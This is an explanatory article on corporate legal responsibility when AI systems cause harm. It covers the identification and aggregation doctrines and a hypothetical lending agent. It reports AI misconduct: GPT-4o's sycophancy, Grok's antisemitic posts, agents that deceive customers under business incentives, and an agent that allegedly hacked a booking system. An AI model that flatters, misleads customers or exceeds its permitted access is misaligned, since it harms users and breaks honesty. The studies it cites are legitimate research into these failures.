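# Who is responsible when a company and an AI model cause harm together

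## How a company and a model produce harm together

Corporate responsibility for artificial intelligence is the area of law and legal theory that deals with companies whose AI systems injure or deceive people. The two main roles are the developer, which trains and supplies a model, and the deployer, which uses it in its own product or operations. One company may play both roles. Responsibility is hard to assign because harm often results from a combination of people's choices about the model's training, permissions and monitoring, and an action by the model that none of those people ordered.

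Courts and legislatures use several competing theories to decide when a company is at fault. Some require a guilty person in senior management. Others are based on the combined knowledge of different employees, or on the company's systems and culture. Some rules also make a company liable without any fault. Whether these theories and rules are enough has become a pressing question as companies hand work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that existing law can cope if lawmakers and courts adjust it in a few places. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, above all for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the US White House would rather rely on lawsuits than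 on new rules, while experts doubt that the law covers agents that go rogue.

### From training to the user's request

A developer first trains a language model to predict text in a very large collection of writing. It then has the model produce responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. These scores, or reward signals, shape much of the finished model's behavior, but not always as the developer intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main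 reward signal, which had kept the flattery down.

Rewarding sales can have a similar side effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, then trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. In a variant that also used the customers' comments, one model beat its earlier version in about 56% of comparisons, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Misrepresentation increased even though the training rewarded only what customers preferred. The increase was small and the customers were simulated, so this is weak evidence about commercial systems.

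Testing and releasing a model take judgment as well as measurement. OpenAI's automated tests of its April update generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy specifically. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good test and trial results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

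The deployer also shapes the model's behavior through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers normally never see, and decides what the model may do, such as issue a refund or send a message that no employee has read. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these instructions change what a model recommends. The researchers recorded which of two options a model recommended without such an instruction, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. An airline's assistant that had recommended a $420 refund in all 20 trials switched to pushing a $150 voucher, and cited the customer's money troubles as a reason. Across nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the deployer's option rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it.

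The developer's choices also affected the results of the same experiment. Three Gemini models followed the instruction in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol followed it in at most 2.1%. The same sentence in a system prompt can therefore be nearly harmless with one model and reliably harmful with another, so the outcome depends on both companies' decisions.

After launch, someone has to watch what the model does by reading logs, collecting complaints or filtering messages before they go out. OpenAI watched early use for two days before it concluded that the update was misbehaving, and the full rollback took about 24 more hours. Users also contribute to harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user had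 set the goal but, as far as the report shows, had not asked the agent to hack anything.

### Grok, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI trained the model and ran the account that answered users on X, so it was both developer and deployer. A few days later, xAI apologized and explained what had happened. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the apology, and a web page titled *groks instructies* reproduces the longer technical account.

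By that account, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use. Staff noticed the replies the next morning and ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to find which part makes the difference. They singled out three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever earlier posts in a thread contained, including hate speech. The company disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after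 the update.

Others placed the cause elsewhere in the chain. Musk at first pointed to the users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had published over the July 4 weekend and which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed it on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was unsurprising from models first trained on unfiltered online data. On July 12 Musk also complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes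 for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. xAI, however, said in its statement that the root cause was independent of the underlying model.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. xAI's experiments can show that this model gave such replies with the three lines and stopped without them, but not that a model with different training would have reacted to the lines the same way. xAI was also investigating itself, and its account names nobody who approved the update or should have caught it. Its remedies included additional pre-release processes, which suggests that the existing ones had let a code change through too easily.

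### Cause, fault and payment

To ask who was responsible for Grok's posts is to ask at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

What caused the harm is a question of fact. Lawyers usually start by asking whether it would have happened without a given act, and by that test the code update, the old instructions, the training and the users' posts may all have been causes. Fault is a judgment about whether someone should have acted differently, given what they knew or ought to have known. Who pays is a separate question, because the loss can fall on a party that did nothing wrong.

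A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that different questions about responsibility for the same harm can have different answers. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, so the car was a cause of the death on any view. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's side, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts, and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks.

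Even the cause of the harm can be hard to establish from outside. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell, from a conversation alone, whether a sales push came from the deployer's instructions or the model's own tendencies. When the deployer had told the assistant to hide its goal, a detector trained only on openly stated goals scored 53, where guessing would score 50. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. If a patient suffers a $100,000 loss that proper treatment would have prevented in 30% of cases, the doctor owes $30,000. Fault may be easier to infer than it seems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact without examining the system's data.

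The cause may also be clear even though no person or company deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### The company as a legal person

In law a company is a person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and in many countries a court can convict it of a crime, separately from the people who own it or work for it. But it has no body and no mind, so people have to act and know things on its behalf. Every legal system therefore needs attribution rules, which determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's own. These rules can vary with the purpose. A shop assistant's promise may bind the company to a contract, although in some countries her dishonesty would not make it guilty of fraud.

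*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for AI-written summaries in its search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Treating the summaries as Google's own words does not show what Google knew or intended, which for many offenses is harder to establish.

For most serious offenses, the prosecution must prove a mental element, or state of mind, as well as the wrongful act. Intent, in the ordinary sense, means acting in order to bring about a result. Knowledge means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. According to Just Security, most ordinary US criminal statutes require knowledge, though prosecutors can sometimes rely instead on willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of those facts. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to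 act as a reasonable person would have, even without being aware of the risk, and it applies mainly in civil law.

Just Security discusses a California case that shows how much responsibility depends on awareness. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs. Neighbors and professionals had told her to muzzle and train them, there had been about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbor. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The state's supreme court later explained that the charge required awareness that her conduct endangered life, but not an intent to kill.

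Knoller herself had received the warnings in that case. In a company, 30 incidents might reach 30 different employees, and then it is far from obvious whose awareness a court should look for.

### Criminal and civil liability

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. Courts cannot imprison a company, so they usually fine it. Germany does not convict companies and relies on administrative fines instead. In a civil case the injured party sues, normally for compensation. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia generally require only that the claim be more likely true than not, while courts in much of continental Europe formally require greater certainty. A company can therefore be acquitted and still owe damages for the same event. Investigators may also consider both kinds of case. More than a dozen US state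 attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. Axios interprets the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

The default civil claim is negligence. American lawyers often explain it with the Learned Hand test, which Herbosch also uses. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would have prevented, and L the size of the loss. If a $5,000 check would have removed a 10% risk of a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $10,000 and a careful company would have paid for the check. With an AI model the difficulty lies mostly in P, because the people who could have estimated it before the harm usually work for the defendant.

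Some rules apply however careful the defendant was. Vicarious liability makes a party liable, without fault of its own, for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employee. Strict liability makes a party liable for causing harm, without proof of fault. When more than one party is liable, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them, and that party must then recover what it can from the rest.

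### The lending-agent example

The following case is invented, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

A lender deploys an agent that it has built on another company's model. The agent talks to customers about loans, and the lender has instructed it to raise loan uptake. It tells 400 customers that a fee is refundable. The fee is not refundable, and each of the 400 loses $500, which makes $200,000 in all. Several people held a piece of the story:

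| Company | Person | What they had done or seen |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testers | Had seen the model invent terms to close sales |
| Lender | Clerk | Had logged 12 complaints |
| Lender | Product manager | Had removed a check on outgoing messages |

Nobody at either company knew all of this, and nobody wanted to deceive customers.

Tests of AI agents have found behavior similar to that in the example. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of AI sales agents, found that they occasionally offered discounts that were not in their scripts, despite explicit instructions to keep to the guidelines. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a situation closer to the example, with 18 models acting as customer-service agents. It first used a neutral question to check that each model could identify what the customer was owed, then gave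 the agents a business incentive to deny it, but no instruction to lie. On average, they made false claims in about a quarter of the cases. GPT-5.5 made none, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. The customers were simulated, so the rates may be different with real ones, but the differences between models suggest that a lender's choice of supplier could matter a good deal.

The missing check has also been used in practice. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a field trial of sales agents on 100 websites, in which a filter compared every price, discount and policy statement with the site's own data before the customer saw it. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells one of the agents, so the trial's sales figures should be treated with caution, but the filter is at least evidence that such a check is practical. A similar filter with access to the lender's fee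 terms could have stopped the false promise.

The example leaves open whether the developer had told the lender what its testers saw and why the product manager removed the check, both of which a real court would want to know.

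## Identification: the company is guilty only through a senior person

Under the identification theory, a company has the mental element of an offense only if someone at or near the top of the company has it. If 30 employees each receive a warning, a court applying this theory will ignore most of the warnings. English courts developed the theory and still rely on it for serious crimes, although Parliament has recently enlarged the group of people whose mental state counts.

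### Why a leader must be guilty

The theory starts from a principle that protects individuals as well as companies. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Lord Morris wrote in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." A civil court may make an employer pay for an employee's wrong because someone has to bear the loss. A criminal conviction also marks the offender as a wrongdoer, so it requires that the offender be personally at fault.

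A court looks for that fault in the company's directors, who have the final say over what the company does. Jeremy Horder, a criminal-law scholar, calls the reasoning behind this a moral argument "by proxy". Directors are moral agents, so if the law treats their acts as the company's, the company gets the same protection against undeserved blame as they do.

It also matters that directors have no superior inside the company to disobey. Suppose a board has just reminded all its managers that it will tolerate no corruption, and a manager pays a bribe anyway to win the company a contract. Horder doubts that it is fair to label the company a briber when its leadership had forbidden the bribe. The same doubt doesn't seem to arise when a director commits the crime.

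Lord Justice Davis (2018), in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor*, also worried that the fine after a conviction would in practice fall on innocent shareholders. That is a reason for caution about fining any company, including one convicted through identification. McNeill, in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, reports that the legal scholar Glanville Williams made much the same complaint and thought identification "little more than a crude personification of the group". Still, identification at least limits such fines to cases in which the people running the company did wrong.

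### From a ship's boilers to a bank's fees

The line of cases began in civil law. A ship belonging to Lennard's Carrying Company had defective boilers, and its cargo of benzine burned. Under a shipping statute, the owner could escape liability if the loss happened without its "actual fault or privity", privity meaning roughly knowledge or consent. *Progress or stagnation?* (Ma and Ryder, 2025) recounts that Mr. Lennard, who managed the ship for the company, had known about the boilers and done nothing. In 1915 the House of Lords held that the company could not dissociate itself from him. Viscount Haldane reasoned that a corporation has no mind or body of its own, so a court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will". Criminal courts took up the idea in 1944, when one held that a haulage company could be guilty of conspiracy through its managing director.

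In *Tesco v Nattrass*, a poster in a Tesco store advertised washing powder at 2 shillings and 11 pence, but the cut-price packets had run out and a customer had to pay a shilling more. The evening before, an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price packets without telling the manager, Mr. Clement, who then wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. The offense, giving a misleading indication of price, required no intent, but Tesco could defend itself by proving that "another person" was to blame and that the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The magistrates thought Tesco's training and inspections were good enough, but convicted the company because they did not regard its own store manager as another person.

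The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid distinguished people who act *for* a company from people who act *as* the company. The board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers belong to the second group. So does anyone the board has given full discretion over part of its work, when acting within that discretion. Tesco's board had not delegated any such discretion. Clement took orders through a chain of inspectors, area controllers and regional directors, and Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine". The case was about whether a company had been careful, but later courts used the same test to decide whether a company had a guilty mind.

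In *R v Andrews-Weatherfoil* (1972), the Court of Appeal quashed a company's conviction for corruption, although a managing director, a technical director and the manager of a housing division had taken part in corrupt dealings over contracts. The judges held that a "high executive" can make a company guilty only if that person has the status and authority to act as the company in the matter at hand. Davis later stressed that, although rank is relevant, the prosecution must also show what authority the person had over the particular function.

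The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) seemed to loosen the rule. Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a portfolio manager, Ng, used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company, as part of a scheme to get at that company's cash. New Zealand law required any large shareholder to disclose its stake once it knew of it. Meridian's board and managing director did not know about the stake, but the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, held that Meridian did. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under the particular law. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty to disclose by keeping its board uninformed, so the knowledge of whoever had authority to buy the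 shares had to be enough.

That approach could have moved the criminal law far from *Tesco*, but the criminal courts mostly refused to use it. In a 2011 case about a paper company, the Court of Appeal would not attribute a manager's state of mind to the company, even though he was in charge of its environmental duties. The *Tesco* test still governs crimes with a mental element, unless the statute creating the offense indicates a broader test.

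The failed prosecution of Barclays showed how demanding that test had become. In 2008 the bank urgently needed capital to avoid a government bailout, and investors from Qatar were among the few willing to provide it. Barclays announced that it would pay them a commission of 1.5%. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud in the UK, alleged that the investors had insisted on 3.25% and that the bank paid the difference, £42 million, under a sham agreement for "advisory services". A second such agreement, for £280 million, followed that autumn. The SFO charged the bank with conspiracy to commit fraud, through its chief executive, John Varley, and other senior executives. It also alleged that a $3 billion loan to Qatar unlawfully financed the purchase of Barclays' own shares.

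Davis had to assume that all this was true, but still refused to let the case against the bank go ahead. The executives had led the negotiations, but the board had reserved the final decision on the fundraising for itself and its finance committee. The SFO itself alleged that the executives had deceived both. To make the bank guilty, the executives would have needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". The SFO objected that this put paper resolutions ahead of who was really in control. Davis answered that, on the SFO's argument, the bank would still have been guilty of conspiring to make the deal even if the committee had become suspicious and stopped it.

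That answer works where the committee really could have said no, but most large companies are organized so that somebody can always say no. Lawyers at Red Lion Chambers concluded that the test looked impossible to meet for any company but a very small one. The prosecutions of the executives also failed. In April 2019 the trial judge ruled that they had no case to answer, and the SFO appealed that ruling in *R v Varley & Ors* (Gross, 2020). By the end of February 2020 all four who stood trial had been acquitted, so nobody proved the fraud that Davis had assumed.

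### Senior managers since 2023

By then Parliament had created separate offenses of failing to prevent certain crimes, and in 2023 it changed the attribution rule itself. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, in force from December 26, 2023, an organization was guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a "senior manager" committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the organization's activities are run, or in running them. The Act's official notes give chief financial officers and chief operating officers as examples, whether or not they sit on the board. People in strategic or compliance roles can also qualify.

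Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 on June 29, 2026, and extended the same test to every criminal offense. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists unauthorized access to computers and unlawfully obtaining personal data among the newly covered crimes, and an AI agent might bring about either. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies of every size, that a good compliance program is no defense, and that the company need not have benefited. A firm could be guilty of a fraud in which its own finance chief stole from it. The company can also be guilty when the manager had no permission to commit the crime, as long as the act was of a type that the job involves, such as making statements about the company's finances.

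The effect of the 2023 test is uncertain, because prosecutors had not brought a case under it by July 2026. Clement would probably still not count, since the Law Commission, which proposed the reform as one of several options, thought that the manager of a single store would usually fall outside the definition. A chief executive like Varley would count, but he would also have to act within his authority. SMB's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) questions how far "apparent" authority, meaning the authority an outsider would reasonably think the person had, would help prosecutors in a case like Barclays, where the bank had made the limits clear to the other side. Even so, negotiating with investors is plainly the type of act that a chief executive's job involves, so prosecutors would have a much better chance than they had in 2018.

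Horder thinks the reform undermines the theory it was supposed to repair. In his view, identification was defensible because directors answer to nobody above them, but senior managers answer to the board. When a senior manager commits a crime that the board has forbidden, the company becomes guilty because an employee disobeyed it, which is vicarious liability. US federal law openly accepts vicarious liability for crimes by employees of any rank. Horder objects that the UK has adopted it for one vaguely defined rank while still describing the company as the criminal. He would rather convict companies of failing to prevent crimes, with a defense for those that took reasonable precautions. McNeill also describes the new test as "simple vicarious liability".

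The argument is convincing for the disobedient manager but weaker for one whom the board has left to set policy in part of the business, because that manager resembles the delegate Lord Reid was willing to treat as the company. Horder himself points out that the old rule had a similar flaw, since one director can deceive the rest of the board, as the SFO said had happened at Barclays. He suggests that identification fits only companies run by one or two people. If so, the 2023 reform mainly made an existing weakness in the theory more obvious.

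### Large firms and ignorant leaders

People have complained that identification favors large companies since *Tesco* was decided. According to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told Parliament in May 1971 that the decision had not significantly affected the protection that the law gave. A member protested that nobody had expected "a large concern like this to escape simply by blaming one of its managers". A shopkeeper who made Clement's mistake would be guilty, and so would his shop, but none of the managers of Tesco's roughly 800 stores could make the company guilty.

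Lord Reid replied that the shopkeeper's counterpart was Clement, not Tesco, and that prosecutors could have charged Clement. Davis added that a large company has to delegate to function, so it would be wrong to presume that it does so to avoid blame. Both replies are fair to the individuals involved, but they do little to deter the company, which may profit from its managers' offenses while the managers take the punishment. Section 250 only partly closes the gap, because running one shop is running a substantial part of the business if the company has two shops but not if it has 800. Horder similarly argues that the editor of one of a company's two newspapers would probably count, but that it is unclear why the editor of one among many should not.

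A more troubling objection is that the rule rewards leaders for not knowing. Ma and Ryder warn that it may discourage boards from supervising their executives, since a board that keeps formal control but learns little can protect the company. Barclays in effect relied on its committee's ignorance as a defense.

Lord Reid denied that a company could avoid liability through a "paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". That is true of offenses like the one in *Tesco*, where the company has to prove that it was careful, but for fraud the prosecution has to prove knowledge and dishonesty, so a director who never asks is safer than one who does. Even so, Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* warns that a company may be at risk if a senior manager in charge of suppliers ignores slavery among them. Some crimes do not require awareness. Anthony Collins' *Liability for the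 acts of senior managers* gives the example of a head of health and safety who commits manslaughter by gross negligence because the company's safety rules were widely ignored. The objection is therefore strongest for crimes of dishonesty, which are also the crimes that a persuasive sales agent's conduct is most likely to resemble.

### When the model acts

Every case so far involved at least one person who had done something wrong, or allegedly had. Identification attributes that person's guilt to the company, so it cannot make a company guilty when no individual is. Section 250 lets prosecutors look for a guilty person among more of a company's managers, but it still applies only if a senior manager "commits an offence". When a model does something that nobody ordered, foresaw or noticed, prosecutors may find that no manager has committed one.

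Identification can still make a company guilty of some harms that involve AI. A senior manager who tells an agent to lie to customers is using it as a tool, much like a letter or a recorded message, and the company is guilty along with the manager. A manager who discovers the lies and lets them continue for profit could also be guilty, although prosecutors would have to show that the agent's statements had become the manager's own. If an agent contributed to someone's death, a senior manager's gross negligence might be enough to convict the company. That leaves cases in which each person made a defensible or merely careless choice and the rest of the harmful conduct was the model's. xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts, which names no one who approved the faulty update, describes a case like this. If such posts amounted to a crime that required intent, that account would give prosecutors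 no senior person whose intent they could attribute to the company.

A model is unlikely to count as a senior manager, even if it does the work of one. Suppose a retailer lets a model set all its prices, order its stock and draw up its staff's shifts. The model in effect runs a substantial part of the business, and Osborne Clarke notes that the test depends on real influence rather than job titles. But the definition of a senior manager begins with "an individual", which in British statutes ordinarily means a human being, whereas "person" also includes companies. Even if a court stretched the word to cover a model, the model would still have to commit an offense, and English law does not treat software as capable of dishonesty or any other guilty state of mind. *Meridian* does not remove this obstacle, because Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge should count as the company's, and the candidates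 were people.

Parliament could change the definition, but it would then need a new justification, because the moral argument for identification depends on the senior person being a moral agent whom others can fairly blame. For now, a retailer that replaces a regional manager with a model has one fewer person whose crime could become the company's. A change in someone else's role may partly offset this. Whoever configures and supervises the model may organize a much larger share of the business than any regional manager did, and so may be more likely to count as a senior manager, but would still have to commit a crime for the company to be guilty through them.

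### The verdict on the lending agent

Suppose the lender and the developer are both in the UK, and prosecutors consider a charge of fraud by false representation. Under the Fraud Act 2006, they must prove that someone dishonestly made a false statement, knew it was or *might be* untrue or misleading, and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

The agent falsely told 400 customers that they could get the fee back. The next step is to find a person who made that statement with the required state of mind. The developer's testers knew that the model sometimes invented terms, but they made no statement to these customers and did not know the lender's fees. The clerk had logged 12 complaints and may have suspected that the statement was false, but did not make it and gained nothing from it. The product manager may have been careless in removing the check on outgoing messages, but nothing suggests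 that the manager had seen the complaints or the test results, or wanted the agent to mislead anyone.

Only after finding an offender would a court ask about rank, and here the old and new rules differ:

| Person | Committed fraud? | Senior enough under *Tesco* and Barclays? | Senior enough under section 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's testers | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Lender's clerk | No | No | No |
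| Lender's product manager | No, on these facts | Only with full discretion from the board | Possibly, if the agent handles a substantial part of the lending |

Neither company is guilty of fraud, because the second column contains no "yes". The $200,000 loss doesn't change that, nor does the fact that the two companies' staff together knew enough to prevent it. The customers may still have a civil claim.

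The result for the lender could be different if the clerk had emailed the 12 complaints to the product manager, and the manager had seen that the promise might be false but kept the agent running because loan uptake was rising. The manager would then have had the knowledge and the intention to gain, and a jury might well find dishonesty. Prosecutors would still have to persuade the court that the manager had made the later promises by leaving the agent running. If they succeeded and the manager counted as senior, the lender would be guilty under section 250, even if its board had banned misleading sales talk. Under the Barclays test, the lender would probably not be guilty, because a product manager rarely has entire autonomy over anything. The developer's position would not change, since nobody there would have received the email.

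## Aggregation: adding up what different employees knew

The lender in the example escaped a fraud conviction even though its staff together had most of the relevant facts. Aggregation, also called the collective knowledge doctrine, is the theory that a court may add up what several employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. US federal courts have accepted it within limits since the 1950s. English courts have refused it, most clearly in two cases about disasters that together killed 200 people.

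### The case for adding up

A trader who works alone, takes a large cash payment and knows that the law requires a report is plainly at fault if she files nothing. If she instead hires one clerk to take the cash and another to keep up with the regulations, the same payment can go unreported without any one person knowing both that it happened and that it needed a report. She divided the work because specialists are cheaper and faster, and she keeps the profit, so it is hard to see why the division should also give her an excuse. Like identification, such an excuse would favor large companies, and it would reward them for keeping their departments from sharing information.

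Some of the early cases concerned trucking companies. A federal statute made it a crime for a carrier to knowingly and willfully keep false records. In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), one employee knew what was in the drivers' logs, another knew what was in a separate set of reports, and nobody in the office knew that the two conflicted. The Tenth Circuit attributed both employees' knowledge to the company and upheld its conviction.

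In *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (1971), the federal district court in Minnesota applied the same reasoning to a firm that used about 300 drivers a day. Some of the firm's logs recorded a driver as off duty, or somewhere else, when he was actually receiving a citation, usually for an overweight load. The company knew about the citations and sometimes paid the fines, but the employees who dealt with them did not handle the logs. A government inspector had warned the company's president about false logs in 1967. When the inspector raised the problem again in 1970, company officials answered that checking the logs would cost too much. The company had a legal duty to police the logs and had chosen not to, so the split in what its employees knew was not just bad luck.

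### United States v. Bank of New England

The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal regulations required banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch, withdrew more than that 31 times. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four checks, all for less than $10,000, and received the total in one bundle of cash. The bank reported none of them until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that the rules did not clearly cover a customer who used several checks. The court disagreed, because the rules were about the amount of cash that changed hands.

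Several groups of employees knew something:

| Who | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Tellers | At least one, Simona Wong, knew that the bank had to report the withdrawals |
| Two head tellers, Murphy and Orlandella | Knew how McDonough withdrew his cash and knew about the duty to report |
| Project coordinator | Had sent managers and head tellers a memo about reporting multiple transactions in one day |
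| Auditor | Had discussed that duty with both head tellers |
| Branch employees | Suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker and was trying to avoid the reports |

On this evidence prosecutors hardly needed aggregation, since the head tellers knew everything that mattered. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury it could find that the bank knew multiple checks required a report if one employee knew this, or if several employees each knew part of the requirement, because the bank knew everything they knew between them. The bank objected that this would make it a criminal for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge into compartments.

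To convict, the jury had to find that the bank had acted willfully as well as knowingly. The judge explained willfulness as a specific intent to disobey the law, and she again gave the jury two ways to find it. An employee might have willfully failed to file, or the bank as an organization might have been flagrantly indifferent to its duty, which the jury could judge from how the bank had informed its staff, checked on them and carried out its own policies. The First Circuit found evidence for both. Wong had testified that Murphy once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer", and employees with strong suspicions had not asked whether they should report him.

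Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, think the court actually relied on Murphy, so the famous instruction made little difference to the result. This is only partly convincing, because Murphy was acquitted of aiding the bank's failures and her one decision could hardly explain 31 convictions. Organizational indifference explains them better, but that is a judgment about how the bank ran itself, not about the sum of what its employees knew.

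The maximum fine was $500,000 for each of the 31 felonies, or $15.5 million, and the appeals court noted that the actual fine was far lower. Hersh, in *Silent Partners*, a reader's letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, put the fine at $1.24 million, or $40,000 per withdrawal, and called for jailing bank officers instead. The bank also paid the Treasury a $31,000 civil penalty, according to Zagaris (1988), in *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act*.

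### Knowledge adds up, intent does not

The main limit of the theory is that combining employees' knowledge doesn't create a guilty purpose that none of them had. Nyquist and colleagues illustrate this with two employees. One certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. The other knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. If a court combines their knowledge, the company knew what it had certified and knew the facts that made the certificate false. But the crime of making a false statement to the government also requires willfulness, and neither employee meant to deceive anyone.

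The leading case refusing to go further is *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a civil case. The company had advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the reuse of slightly radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, despite its ties to businesses with a stake in the subject. A jury found it liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss from those who knowingly submit false claims. The trial judge had told the jurors to pool what all the employees knew, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., set the verdict aside. The Act requires at least deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), by the law firm Crowell, summarizes the ruling as saying that the government may not prove this by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

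Criminal courts have been just as cautious. Prosecutors came closest to a combined intent in a case against Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, over pipeline safety. They had told a grand jury that it could charge the company based on all its employees' actions, and in 2015 the judge let the indictment stand. But at trial he told the jury that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

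Even so, courts have accepted that a company could be deliberately ignorant if it was organized so that it would not learn the facts. Where a regulation imposes a specific duty, plain indifference to that duty may also be enough to show willfulness, as it was for the truckers. But US prosecutors are now reluctant to rely on aggregation. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that foreign-bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories".

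There are good reasons for the caution. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott imagines a tax preparer that files a return with false information while the only employee who knows it is false is out sick. If aggregation had no limits, the firm would count as having filed it knowingly. Some scholars would therefore require willful blindness, but Elliott thinks it is contradictory to say that a company has the facts and is also avoiding them. He would ask whether the company's internal controls could gather and act on the information the law required. A tax preparer whose controls normally worked would then be safe. This seems a better question, though it is again mostly about the quality of the organization.

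Aggregation can also discourage companies from finding things out. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, points out that the audits and compliance programs that help a company prevent crime also produce knowledge that can make its conduct criminal. A lender, for example, could reduce what it knows by no longer logging complaints. Part of his remedy is to ask how similar companies would have handled the same information, so that a company could not gain much by handling it unusually badly.

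### The ferry and the train

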